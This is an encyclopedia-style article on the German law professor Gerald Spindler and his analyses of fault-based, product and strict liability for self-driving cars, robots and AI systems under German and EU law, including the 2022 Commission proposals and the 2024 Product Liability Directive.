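# Gerald Spindler on civil and product liability for AI in German and EU law

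## Spindler and the liability law he worked with

Gerald Spindler (1960–2023) was a German law professor at the University of Göttingen who wrote for some twenty years on who should pay when software, robots and AI systems cause harm. His work on liability includes articles on self-driving cars and robots, which he published from 2015, and his 2023 analyses of two laws the European Commission had proposed for AI and other products.

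His early research was in company law. According to the University of Göttingen's *Chair Holder*, he studied law and economics in Frankfurt, Hagen, Geneva and Lausanne, took a doctorate in 1993 with a comparative study of corporate groups, and finished a second thesis in 1996 on the organisational duties of companies. The second thesis is relevant here because German courts judge a manufacturer largely by how it organised its production and checks. Spindler moved to Göttingen in 1997, where his chair covered civil law, commercial and economic law, comparative law, and multimedia and telecommunications law. He advised German and European legislators on internet law, including the EU's E-Commerce Directive, and from 2018 or 2019 he sat on an EU expert group on the legal issues of new technologies, particularly AI. He also founded and co-edited JIPITEC, an open access law journal, according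 to JurOA's *Gerald Spindler* (2022).

Spindler died on 11 September 2023, aged 62. The obituary from the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023), lists his fields as corporate, capital markets, internet, IT, copyright and e-commerce law.

The law Spindler worked with gives an injured person three main ways to claim compensation. The person can argue that someone was at fault, that a product was defective, or, for a few dangerous activities such as running a car, only that the activity caused the harm. Contract law offers a fourth way, but, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, only against someone with whom the injured person has a contract. A pedestrian, for example, has no contract with the maker of the car that hit them. Claimants often combine these grounds in one lawsuit.

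### Fault-based liability and the duties of manufacturers

Under § 823(1) of the German Civil Code (BGB), anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right", whether intentionally or negligently, must pay for the resulting damage. The claimant has to establish an injury to one of these interests, conduct by the defendant that caused it, unlawfulness, fault, and a loss. Purely financial harm, such as a day's lost trading after a program crashes, is usually not covered. Under § 823(2), a person who is at fault in breaking a statute meant to protect others is also liable.

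Anyone can be the defendant in such a claim. The University of Würzburg's *Liability issues in the context of robotics, automation and ai* names the manufacturer, programmer and seller of a machine as possible defendants. For manufacturers, though, the courts have turned the general standard of care into more specific duties, and lawyers call the result producer liability.

A manufacturer must design the product to be reasonably safe, run its production so that faulty items do not leave the factory, and instruct users about the dangers that remain. A 1972 judgment, summarised in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, shows how far the duty to instruct goes. A patient needed an amputation after an anaesthetic went into an artery instead of a vein. The manufacturer had warned against injecting the drug into an artery, but it was still liable because it had said too little about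 how dangerous the drug was and because doctors could not always avoid the mistake. The doctor's own negligence did not relieve it of liability.

The monitoring duty begins once the product is on the market. The manufacturer must watch how the product performs in use and respond to emerging dangers with a warning, a withdrawal or a recall. A recall does not require an accident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that a possible defect in all the products of a batch is enough, even if nobody has proved that any single item is faulty. Of all these duties, monitoring perhaps suits software best, because its maker can keep changing it after the sale.

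The hard part for a claimant is proving that the manufacturer broke one of these duties. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dealt with this in *BGHZ 51, 91* (1968), which German lawyers know as the chicken-pest case. In November 1963 a vet inoculated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. Within days the disease broke out, and more than 4,000 birds died. Laboratories found bacteria and active virus in bottles from the same batch of vaccine. An expert thought it highly probable that the bacteria had got in while staff poured the vaccine by hand into large bottles, but nobody could establish exactly what had gone wrong or whether the management was to blame. Contract law did not help the farmer, because the vet had bought the vaccine.

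The court left the farmer to prove that the vaccine was defective and that the defect had killed her chickens. It reversed the burden of proof on fault, so the manufacturer had to show that it was not to blame. The court reasoned that the manufacturer organises and oversees production, while the size of the business and its technical processes make it practically impossible for an outsider to find the cause of a defect. If the cause stays unknown but lies within the manufacturer's sphere, the manufacturer should bear that uncertainty. The company could not show that it was free of fault. Its own expert called the bottling methods acceptable but also recommended improvements, which the court found neither technically nor financially excessive. In 1991 the same court applied the rule to small businesses too, in a case about salmonella at a wedding breakfast.

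The reversal covers only fault, so the claimant must still prove defect and causation. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that it took proper care. Taylor Wessing gives the example of a producer whose processes and quality control matched the state of the art, and who may therefore not be liable for an occasional defective item. The reversal also applies only to producers, so a claimant suing a person or firm that merely used a machine has to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

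Some scholars wanted the Bundesgerichtshof to go further in 1968 and hold manufacturers liable without fault. German statutes impose such liability only for particular dangers, and the court refused to extend it to products, holding that this was a matter for the legislature.

### Product liability under the 1985 directive

In *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the Council of the European Communities made producers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, because it considered this the only way to share the risks of modern technical production fairly. Germany implemented the directive through the Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG), officially the *Gesetz über die Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1989), which was in force throughout Spindler's career at Göttingen. According to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the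 Bundestag passed a successor in October 2026 to implement the 2024 Product Liability Directive.

The directive defines "producer" broadly. The term covers the makers of the finished product, its components and its raw materials, any firm that puts its own name or trade mark on the product, and the importer into the Community. A supplier also counts if nobody can identify the producer and the supplier does not name one within a reasonable time. If several of these are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A "product" means any movable thing, and electricity. The text does not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades over whether it counted as a product.

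The claimant must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account how the producer presented it, what use the producer could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. Because the test concerns safety rather than quality, a navigation program that is merely slow is not defective in this sense. A product also does not become defective just because a better one comes out later.

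Compensation covers death, personal injury and some property damage. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, and a threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account before the euro) applies to other property. The damaged item must be of a kind that people normally use privately, and the claimant must have used it mainly that way. If a faulty robot wrecks a factory's machines, the factory owner gets no compensation for them under these rules and has to claim under § 823 instead. Claims lapse three years after the injured person knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and in any case ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless the claimant has already sued.

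The producer can escape by proving one of a short list of facts:

- it did not put the product into circulation;
- the defect probably did not exist when it did so;
- it did not make or distribute the product as part of a business;
- the defect resulted from compliance with mandatory public rules;
- in the case of a component, the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in the instructions of that product's maker;
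- the state of scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The last of these is the development risk defence. The directive let each member state abolish it, but Germany kept it, in § 1(2) no. 5 of the ProdHaftG. The Bundesgerichtshof considered its scope in *BGH 129, 353* (1995). In 1990 a nine-year-old girl was about to pick up a bottle of mineral water at her parents' house when it exploded and damaged her left eye. The bottler refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour, on a line with several visual checks, an electronic scanner and a pressure chamber. The lower courts dismissed her claims. They found that the bottler had not been negligent, because its controls were state of the art even though they had missed a hairline crack. They also found that the development risk defence protected it under the ProdHaftG,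 because nobody could have detected the crack.

The Bundesgerichtshof reversed this. It held that the defence covers only dangers in a product's design that no available means could have revealed at the time. One bad bottle among many sound ones is a manufacturing defect, and the risk of such bottles exploding had long been known. The bottler therefore had to compensate the girl for her material losses, however careful it had been. Her claim for pain and suffering depended on fault under the BGB, because the ProdHaftG did not cover such claims until a reform in 2002. The lower court had to reconsider whether the checks were good enough, given that some inspectors had to examine four bottles every second.

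The European Court of Justice also read the defence narrowly in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, regardless of what is usual in the producer's industry.

### Strict liability: the keeper of a car

Under § 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (StVG, 2003), the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property, even if no one was at fault and the vehicle had no defect. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, and is not necessarily its owner or driver. The claimant has to show the harm, that it arose from the vehicle's operation, and who the keeper is, but not why the vehicle behaved as it did.

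Courts read "operation" broadly. Teaching slides from the University of Augsburg give as examples a stationary car, someone slipping after an accident, and even a bite from a dog that a car had just hit. A mower working in a field was not covered.

The keeper cannot easily escape this liability. One exception is force majeure, which Bezzenberger (2007), in *StVG-Schema*, describes as an event wholly foreign to the operation of the vehicle that nobody could foresee or prevent. This is extremely rare, according to the Augsburg slides. A failure of the car's own brakes or software would hardly qualify, since it comes from inside the vehicle. The keeper is also normally not liable if someone took the car without permission and the keeper was not to blame. People who were helping to operate the vehicle, especially the driver, cannot claim under § 7, and a claimant's own carelessness reduces the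 claim.

The Act offsets this severity by capping the keeper's liability at five million euros for deaths and injuries from one accident and one million for property damage. Both caps double if the damage arose from the use of an automated or autonomous driving function. The driver is also liable, but can avoid liability by showing that they were not at fault. The keeper must have insurance, so, as the University of Würzburg notes, the injured person always has a solvent party to claim from.

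Germany has similar rules for a few other technologies. The *Liability Act 1978* makes railway operators liable for accidents, and the owners of power lines and gas pipes liable for the harm these cause, again with caps and an exception for force majeure. The legislator wrote each rule for a specific danger. German law has no general clause for dangerous machines, and after the 1968 judgment the courts could not create one.

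| Route | Who is liable | What the claimant must prove | How the defendant escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability (§ 823 BGB) | Anyone at fault, including manufacturer, programmer or user | Injury, causation and fault; against a manufacturer, a defect in place of fault | By contesting the claimant's proof; a manufacturer must prove that it took due care |
| Product liability (1985 directive, ProdHaftG) | Producer, component maker, importer, sometimes the supplier | Damage, defect and causation | By proving a listed defence, such as development risk |
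| Strict liability (§ 7 StVG) | Keeper of the vehicle | Injury from the vehicle's operation | Force majeure, or use without permission that the keeper did not enable |

### Where software and learning systems strain these rules

The people who drafted these rules were thinking of vaccines, bottles and cars. A learning system is different because its developers train it on data and do not completely fix its behaviour in advance. It may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way they neither chose nor foresaw. This makes fault harder to establish under § 823 BGB, because negligence presupposes that a careful developer could have foreseen the harm. Under the 1985 directive, if a system keeps learning after delivery and then injures someone, its producer can argue that the defect arose after delivery. The injured person could reply that a system able to learn such behaviour was defective from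 the start, and it is not clear which argument a court would accept.

The development risk defence is also hard to apply to AI. A flaw in a program is usually present in every copy, so it looks like a design defect, the kind the defence covers. But the Bundesgerichtshof denied the bottler the defence partly because the danger was well known, and it is equally well known that learning systems make mistakes in new situations. Much therefore depends on whether a court describes the danger as the general tendency to err, which any developer knows about, or as the particular error that caused the accident, which perhaps nobody could have found.

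Liability is also harder to assign when several people contribute to one result. Magnus (2020), writing on self-driving cars, asks whether the producer, the keeper, the user or several of them should be liable, and adds the risk that an outsider hacks the program. Diestel, in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, frames the issue as balancing the interests of the victim against those of the keeper, user and manufacturer. The directive helps the victim somewhat, because producers who are liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, and a hacker's part in the accident does not reduce a producer's liability if a defect also contributed. But the victim must still trace the harm to a defect in somebody's product, and the supplier of a software component can blame the design of the system around it.

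That is difficult when nobody can see why the system acted as it did. In the chicken-pest case a laboratory could find bacteria in a bottle, but a trained neural network consists of a very large number of numerical values, and even the people who built it often cannot explain a particular decision by examining them. The Bundesgerichtshof reversed the burden of proof in 1968 because outsiders could not see into a factory, and its reasoning fits such software rather well. However, the reversal helps only a claimant who has already proved a defect, and it does not help against a hospital or firm that merely uses the system. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can avoid the problem by suing the keeper, but a patient injured by a surgical robot has no such claim.

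## 2015–2019: self-driving cars, robots and the case for strict liability

From 2015 Spindler applied these rules to self-driving cars and robots. He published articles on such topics in the journals *Computer und Recht* (2015) and *JuristenZeitung* (2016). In his lecture slides *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge* (2016), he considered each possible defendant and asked whether civil liability law needed reform.

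Spindler treated the self-driving car as one example of "intelligent agents" and robots. Such software can adapt to new surroundings and learn its driver's preferences, though he did not think it could fundamentally reprogram itself. Like all software, it contains errors, and its behaviour is also only partly predictable.

Suppose a sheet of plastic blows in front of a self-driving car. The software misclassifies it as a solid obstacle and steers the car on to the pavement, breaking a pedestrian's leg. Nobody programmed this reaction, and it never occurred in testing. Spindler listed six parties who might be involved in such a case: the keeper, the driver, the insurer, the car manufacturer, the software manufacturer and the operator of the data network. He considered only non-contractual claims.

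### The keeper and the driver

The pedestrian's easiest claim is against the keeper under § 7 StVG, and Spindler saw no reason in principle to abandon this liability for self-driving cars. The law had made keepers strictly liable because they used a dangerous technology that nobody could fully control. This reason applied to the first cars and applies again to software whose decisions nobody can fully predict. He added that the pedestrian can do very little to protect themselves, while the keeper decides whether to use the technology at all, which is true whether a person or software is steering.

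A decision by the software is not force majeure, just as a brake failure would not be. Diestel argues that even a self-driving car that makes no mistakes remains a source of danger, because a small child may still run in front of it.

The driver is in a better position, because a driver is liable only if at fault. Spindler thought an unforeseeable action by the software could excuse a driver who had taken all reasonable precautions. These include checking the system and installing updates before the journey, and monitoring the system along the way. The excuse might fail if the car had steered strangely the week before and the driver had kept using it.

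It is harder to say how closely the driver has to watch. Spindler pointed out that self-driving would be impossible in practice if the law required drivers to be constantly ready to take over. He suggested applying the principle German courts use when people divide up work. Each person may normally rely on the others to do their part, as a surgeon relies on an anaesthetist, unless there is reason for doubt.

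The German legislator later took a similar approach. Since 2017, a driver who hands over to a highly or fully automated system can avoid liability by complying with specific duties in the StVG. Diestel argues that driver liability no longer applies in a car that needs no driver. The person who orders the journey must still check the car for obvious defects beforehand and must not interfere with the steering on the way.

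### The manufacturer and its software supplier

The pedestrian could also sue the car manufacturer. Spindler thought the old argument over whether software is a product did not matter here, because the software is part of the car, which is certainly a product. Under § 823 BGB the manufacturer's design duties increase with the danger, so they are particularly strict for a car that steers itself. Spindler also thought the duty to instruct was extensive, and noted that the duty to monitor might conflict with data protection.

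But the manufacturer may escape liability in this example. It is not liable for development errors or for dangers that nobody could have foreseen, although Spindler expected the law to set a high standard for the state of the art. A manufacturer would probably be liable if it had skipped an established test, but might not be if it had done everything possible at the time. The pedestrian could then claim only against the keeper. Strict liability for the keeper is therefore most valuable when the harm was unforeseeable, which is the kind of case most typical of learning software.

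If the swerve also wrecks the car, product liability may not compensate its owner, because it does not cover damage to the defective product itself. German courts sometimes treat a defective part as separate from the rest of the product, so that damage spreading from the part to the rest counts as damage to property. Spindler thought this would depend on whether the steering system was separable from the car, which in turn depended on how the manufacturer had built it.

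Spindler also asked whether the law requires manufacturers to keep supplying updates beyond what their contracts promise. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of civil law at the Humboldt University in Berlin, cites Spindler's 2015 article as opposing a wider duty to fix cars already on the road (*Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme*, 2019, first published in 2017). Wagner favours such a duty. He reads the case law as normally requiring only a warning because a warning is cheap and a recall is expensive. But once a manufacturer has written a software update for its new cars, sending it to the old ones costs hardly more than sending a warning.

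If the manufacturer had discovered the problem with plastic sheets three months before the accident and corrected it in new cars, then on Wagner's view it should have sent the correction to the older car as well. If the owner had refused a free update, the risk would have passed to the owner, and if the manufacturer had stopped developing that line of cars, a warning would have been enough. Wagner's argument seems hard to answer where the update already exists, but it is weaker where someone would first have to develop one.

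A supplier of software or maps has its own duties as a producer, including a duty to monitor. Its duty to instruct is lighter the more the car manufacturer already knows. A car manufacturer that has paid compensation can try to recover the money from the supplier, but it has to prove that the supplier's software caused the accident. Spindler therefore recommended log files in the car and thorough audits of suppliers.

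### Proving that "the software did it"

When software, hardware and a person interact, each defendant can blame something else. Spindler described this as a practical problem of causation, which he called "the software did it". If a driver blamed the software, an injured pedestrian who had to disprove this by examining the code would find it almost impossible.

Spindler argued that the injured person should not have to carry this burden. A driver who blames faulty software has to prove that it was faulty, while the pedestrian can probably rely on prima facie evidence, which means that a court may infer a fact from the normal course of events until someone gives it reason to doubt. If a car ends up on the pavement, for example, the court can normally infer that somebody steered badly. More generally, Spindler wanted the burden of proof reversed, together with technical records of what the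 car had done.

German law now requires some of these records. Under § 63a StVG, a car with highly or fully automated functions stores its position and the time when control passes between driver and system, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when a technical fault occurs. In the example, these data would show that the system was steering and had not prompted the driver to take over, which would clear an otherwise careful driver.

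A log file would not show why the software mistook plastic for an obstacle. An expert would need the sensor data to explain the mistake, and perhaps could not explain it even then. Log files can therefore show who was in control, but they may not show whether the product was defective. The burden of proof still matters for proving a defect, so it makes sense that Spindler made proposals on both logging and the burden of proof.

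### Innovation, and the areas without strict liability

Spindler defended strict liability against the common objection that it makes new technology too expensive and so holds back innovation. He accepted that this had been true in the early phases of industrialisation. But people had bought cars in huge numbers under a strict liability rule, and he took this as evidence that the rule was right. He also pointed out that the law caps a car keeper's liability.

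His other reply was that insurers collect information from many accidents, so they can see which systems fail and adjust their terms. An insurer that keeps paying for accidents caused by the same kind of swerve has a reason to charge more for that model, which also puts pressure on the manufacturer.

The historical argument is weaker than the one about insurance. The success of the car shows that a technology can spread under strict liability, but cars might have spread faster without it. Keepers could bear the cost because their liability was capped and insured.

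Spindler thought the law worked much better for cars than for other areas of information technology, particularly IT security. He thought reform was necessary where no strict liability exists, because the injured person faces the problems of causation and proof and has no keeper to claim from. He argued that if nobody can fully control a technology, the law should combine official supervision, liability and technical standards.

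In *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things*, Spindler (2019) moved from cars to robots and connected devices. The chapter came out of a colloquium in Münster in April 2018. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), who edited the conference volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, distinguished between making the producer responsible and creating a specific liability for the operator or user. They discussed Spindler's chapter under operator and user liability, and Wagner's under producer liability. They also doubted whether another form of strict liability, like the one legislators once introduced for steam trains, would be enough for AI.

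### Wagner: liability follows control

Spindler and Wagner agreed on many points. Like Spindler, Wagner wanted to keep the keeper's liability for the time being, and he cited Spindler's 2015 article to support his view that manufacturers of self-driving cars should not be exempt from product liability. Both opposed a proposal to reduce that liability so that new cars would not become too expensive.

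Wagner replies that keepers pay for accidents in any case, either through insurance premiums or the price of the car. The choice between keeper and manufacturer therefore has to depend on who will prevent more accidents. A manufacturer that never has to pay has less reason to build a safe car, although it still has a reputation to protect.

They disagreed about who should be primarily liable. In his contribution to *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/ Haftung beim autonomen Fahren* (2023), a collection of summaries for the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on traffic law, Wagner argued that liability should follow control, and that manufacturers control how digital products behave even after selling them. In the long run he would replace the keeper's liability with strict liability for manufacturers. Until fully autonomous cars are normal, he would keep the present system because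 it gives the injured person one place to claim. He also welcomed the European Commission's decision not to adopt the European Parliament's 2020 proposal for strict liability of AI operators.

### The working group: no general rule

The justice ministers of the German states set up a working group on digital law in 2015. Its April 2019 report, published by Justiz NRW, examined self-driving cars and medical devices and found no need for a general strict liability rule for autonomous systems.

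The group accepted that an operator is a suitable person to hold liable, because operators create a source of danger by acquiring the machine and maintain that source by keeping the machine. But the group thought that strict liability also requires a "special danger", and that a machine does not pose one simply by being autonomous. The legislator would have to consider how much damage each type of product could do and to whom.

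The group thought manufacturers should be liable without fault only if the product is defective. Otherwise they would be liable merely for having caused the harm, even though somebody else decided to use the machine. The group did not think difficulties of proof justified liability without a defect, because they also occur in cases that do not involve autonomous systems, but they might justify reversing the burden of proof. The group also suggested that the authorities should perhaps approve only autonomous cars that carry a black box.

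It rejected the idea, raised in a European Parliament resolution of February 2017, that a robot itself might be liable. In the lecture, Spindler listed only people and firms as parties.

Like Spindler, the group concluded that the existing rules were suitable for cars. It saw a gap for medical devices but did not think it serious enough to justify changing the rules. The gap arises because, as a machine takes over more of a doctor's work, the doctor's duties shrink to choosing, supervising and maintaining it, so the treatment itself may involve no negligence. The group argued that medical devices must go through an approval procedure, that patients consent to treatment after hearing about the risks, and that they can claim against the manufacturer if the device is defective.

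This reply does not help much when a learning system makes an unforeseen decision, since the patient may be unable to prove any defect. The group limited its conclusion to systems that do not learn in use. Experts had told it not to expect self-learning medical devices in the foreseeable future, and it acknowledged that such devices might make responsibility unclear. Spindler's lecture started from software that learns, which explains part of the disagreement.

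### Who controls the risk, and who can insure it?

The manufacturer increasingly has control over the risk. According to the figures Wagner cites, driver error causes about 66 per cent of accidents with injuries in Germany, while a defective vehicle reportedly plays a part in fewer than one per cent of car accidents. If software replaces the driver, most of the remaining accidents will involve something the manufacturer designed. The keeper in the example could have prevented the swerve only by not using the car.

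However, that decision is also a form of control, the one Spindler relied on. A keeper who drives twice as far exposes pedestrians to roughly twice the risk. Wagner concedes that a manufacturer's liability cannot influence how far people drive, because the buyer pays for it once, in the price of the car, and can then drive as much as they like. Ordinary insurance premiums reflect distance only crudely. He proposes that manufacturers keep the cars and charge people for using them, as car-sharing firms do. The manufacturer would then effectively be the keeper, and the dispute over which of them should pay would largely disappear.

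Insurance is a reason to hold the keeper liable, at least on the road. Keepers must be insured, injured pedestrians can claim directly from the insurer, and a compensation fund covers uninsured and unidentified vehicles. Martin Stadler of the insurer Allianz told the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag that he expected accident victims to keep claiming from the keeper's insurer. Hacking is a weak point because, according to Diestel, an attack that nobody could prevent can count as force majeure. Justiz NRW's working group insisted that the victim must have a claim against the insurer or the fund in that case too.

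The insurer that pays the pedestrian takes over the pedestrian's claims against the manufacturer. Wagner expects insurers to settle most of these cases, often through agreements that divide the costs at a flat rate. A system centred on the keeper can therefore still put pressure on manufacturers. But the insurer must prove a defect, just as the pedestrian would have, and may fail if nobody could have foreseen the software's decision. The cost then stays with keepers, and the manufacturer is affected only if higher premiums put buyers off. Wagner's demand for stronger claims against manufacturers therefore addresses a weakness in Spindler's position on cars.

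Outside road traffic, the working group's approach has more problems. If a cleaning robot in a railway station makes the same kind of mistake and knocks someone over, that person has not agreed to any risk. But the robot is probably too slow and light to count as a special danger, so they would have to prove negligence or a defect. Spindler's call for reform covers this case, but a new claim against the station's cleaning firm would be worth little if the firm had no money and no insurance. Strict liability works so well for cars because the law also requires insurance.

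## 2020–2023: the EU proposals, his criticism and the law that followed

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, a form of liability that Germany had only for a few technologies such as cars. For all other AI systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault, as the legal scholar Herbert Zech explains in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*. An operator was anyone who had some control over the system's risks and benefited from its use, which could include a firm that supplied data and technical support in the background. The draft required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance, released them from liability only in cases of force majeure, and capped their liability at two million euros for death or injury. This is close to the German rule for car keepers.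 Zech adds that the draft did not fully settle what manufacturers were responsible for.

The European Commission's proposals of 28 September 2022, by contrast, contained no strict liability for operators. One draft revised product liability and so concerned mainly manufacturers. The other, the AI Liability Directive, made it easier to prove fault-based claims. The Commission was worried that uncertainty about liability was discouraging firms from using AI. It cited a survey in which 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI, but had not yet done so, named liability as an obstacle.

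Spindler analysed both drafts in two long papers. He posted one, *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, online in January 2023. The other, *The EU Commission's Proposals for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, opens *Challenges of Law and Technology* (2023), which he edited with José Hernán Muriel Ciceri and which was published after his death. He contributed to *Liability for AI* (2023), a volume based on a colloquium held in Münster in November 2022.

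### Software, data and connected services

The product liability draft counted software as a product, whether it runs inside a device or in the cloud, and made its developer liable as a manufacturer. This ended the old dispute over whether software is a product. Spindler called the reform long overdue and "a small revolution".

Spindler was just as struck by the draft's rules on connected services, which covered a digital service if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, such as the traffic data for a navigation system. He concluded that suppliers of data for AI systems could also be liable without fault. Suppose a firm sells a car manufacturer training images in which every object on the road is solid, and the car therefore swerves to avoid a plastic sheet and injures a pedestrian. On his reading, the pedestrian could claim from the data firm as well as the manufacturer.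 Under § 823 BGB, the manufacturer might have escaped liability by showing that it had chosen and checked its supplier carefully.

He was more worried about the limits of the new definition. The draft excluded source code, the text that programmers write, as mere information, but included code that a machine can execute. Spindler asked how courts should treat program libraries, which control nothing themselves but become part of other programs, and thought they should count as products. The draft also exempted open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. But some software, such as the database program MySQL, comes under both a free and a commercial licence, and some firms give a program away and charge for maintaining it. An injured person often cannot tell which arrangement applies.

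The draft also covered the loss or corruption of data, unless the owner used the data only for professional purposes. Spindler expected this to affect the BGB too. If consumers can claim for lost data without proving fault, it is hard to explain why § 823(1) should not protect data at all.

Spindler found it remarkable that the draft allowed no cap on compensation. Germany had obtained the option of a cap in 1985 and set it at 85 million euros. Strict liability is rarely unlimited, and he doubted whether firms could insure against unlimited liability, particularly since the draft now covered lost data.

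The 2024 Product Liability Directive kept the proposal's coverage of software and connected services, its exemption for non-commercial open-source software, and its ban on liability caps. Its rule on data is narrower than the proposal's because it excludes any data used for professional purposes.

### Products that change after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, the producer of a learning system could argue that the defect had arisen after delivery. The 2022 draft required courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If the manufacturer kept control of the product after the sale, the relevant date was when that control ended.

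Spindler took this to mean that manufacturers must design learning systems so that they do not acquire dangerous behaviour, and he noted that the draft did not limit this duty to reasonable precautions. He also pointed out that manufacturers usually keep monitoring their AI systems long after the sale, so the producer's argument would seldom succeed.

The same reasoning weakens the development risk defence. The draft kept the defence and made it compulsory for every member state, but the defence depended on what the manufacturer could have known until its control over the product ended. If other cars of the same model swerve to avoid plastic sheets in the year after the sale, the manufacturer can no longer say that nobody could have discovered the danger. Spindler therefore thought the defence would usually be unavailable for AI systems.

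*Development risks defence in the digital age*, a 2024 article, favoured abolishing the defence for digital products or interpreting it very restrictively, because manufacturers could otherwise use AI's unpredictability to escape liability. The 2024 directive keeps the defence but again allows member states to depart from it, within limits.

The draft's other important change was that a manufacturer in control of a product could not escape liability if the defect resulted from a missing update that was necessary for safety. Spindler read this as an implied duty to supply security updates, independent of any contract, and he approved of it. According to Wagner, Spindler had opposed a wider duty to fix cars already on the road in 2015. He may have changed his mind, or thought that such a duty should come from the legislator.

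He also noticed that, since the duty depended on control, a manufacturer could apparently avoid it by never offering long-term support. The 2024 directive largely closes this gap, because a manufacturer that can supply updates, itself or through someone else, counts as being in control. The law firm Freshfields sees this as a de facto obligation to keep products in line with current safety standards.

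Some of his other objections still apply. An owner who fails to install an update cannot hold the manufacturer liable, but Spindler asked what happens if the owner never heard about the update, and how the manufacturer could prove otherwise. He also criticised the time limit on claims, which expire ten years after the product first went on the market. A faulty update in the eleventh year might therefore injure someone who can no longer sue. The period restarts only if the update changes the product substantially, and the 2024 directive has the same rule.

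### Getting evidence and presuming a defect

The draft left the burden of proof with the injured person but made it lighter in two ways.

The first was disclosure, which allows a claimant who presents a plausible case to ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, including reports it must write for the purpose. For AI systems, Spindler expected claimants to ask for source code, training data and records of how the system behaved during training and in use. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets.

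Spindler praised the idea of court-ordered disclosure but thought the rule too loose. It did not make clear how precisely a claimant had to describe the documents, and he feared that people would sue on slight grounds in the hope of finding evidence. He also thought that restricting access to a small group or blacking out passages of the court record would not protect confidential material well enough. He would have preferred to let only a neutral expert, bound to secrecy, see it, as happens in German patent cases. The 2024 directive keeps disclosure orders and also allows defendants to request evidence from claimants.

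The draft's other tool was a set of presumptions. The court presumes that a product was defective in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer disobeys a disclosure order;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The Commission's example of an obvious malfunction was an exploding glass bottle, as in the Bundesgerichtshof's 1995 case. Spindler thought the presumption about safety rules could apply when a high-risk system lacked the documentation or recording functions that the EU's AI Act requires. Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

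A further presumption covered cases in which technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. The claimant then had to show only that the product contributed to the damage and that a defect probably caused it. Spindler asked why anyone would still face such difficulties after obtaining the manufacturer's documents, and suggested a fixed order in which disclosure comes first. The 2024 directive follows much the same order, applying its presumption when the difficulties remain despite disclosure. This order is sensible for neural networks, because a claimant may receive every number in a network and still be unable to explain why it made a car swerve.

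Spindler also thought these presumptions were stronger than the prima facie evidence he had relied on for self-driving cars. A serious doubt is enough to defeat prima facie evidence, but to defeat a presumption, the manufacturer would have to prove that the product was not defective or did not cause the damage. IADC, an association of defence lawyers, calls the shift in the burden of proof under the new directive a significant challenge for manufacturers.

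These rules still stop short of strict liability as it applies to car keepers. *Product Liability in the Age of AI* points out that a court looking for a defect must ask whether the product met a safety standard, which resembles asking whether someone was careless. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI liability directives*, calls the contrast between a fault-based proposal and a supposedly strict one fictional. Spindler described product liability as strict, but he too treated it as depending on a defect.

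### The AI Liability Directive and Spindler's stricter model

The second draft concerned claims that depend on fault, particularly those against firms that merely use AI. For example, if a cleaning firm ignores an instruction to wipe its robot's sensors every day and the robot knocks someone over in a railway station, § 823 BGB requires the injured person to prove that the firm was careless and that this carelessness caused the accident. Causation is hard to prove because the robot might have made the same mistake with clean sensors.

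The draft would have helped with both. If the robot was a high-risk system, a court could have ordered the firm to disclose its records. If the injured person proved that the firm had breached a relevant duty, and a link between that breach and the robot's behaviour was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm. According to the European Commission, the firm could have rebutted this presumption, for example by proving that the accident had another cause.

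Spindler found the draft much too cautious. He wrote that it fell far short of what the Parliament and an expert group advising the Commission had recommended, since both had favoured strict liability. The Commission wanted to avoid slowing down AI development, but Spindler did not see why operators needed protection for the sake of innovation when the Commission's other draft imposed liability without fault on manufacturers and their suppliers, who do most of the developing.

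The Commission could reply that it also wanted more firms to adopt AI, and its survey was about firms that planned to do so. A hospital that fears unlimited claims may decide not to buy a surgical robot. But that fear is a better argument for caps on liability and for insurance, both of which were in the Parliament's draft, than for leaving patients to prove negligence.

He also criticised the draft's scope. The draft adopted the AI Act's definition of AI, which he considered too broad because it included ordinary software whose behaviour is predictable. It also did not apply if a person made the final decision on the system's advice, so the new rules would not have helped a patient whose doctor followed a program's wrong recommendation. The Commission assumed that causation is easier to prove in such cases, but Spindler was not convinced. He also doubted whether this exception was consistent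 with the AI Act, which requires human supervision of high-risk systems.

The draft set only minimum standards, so Germany could have kept its stricter rule for car keepers. In *AI Liability*, a policy brief from the think tank cep, Kullas and Harta approved of leaving member states free to go further. Spindler thought the draft might still have affected the technical supervisor whom German law requires for autonomous cars, because that person is liable only for fault.

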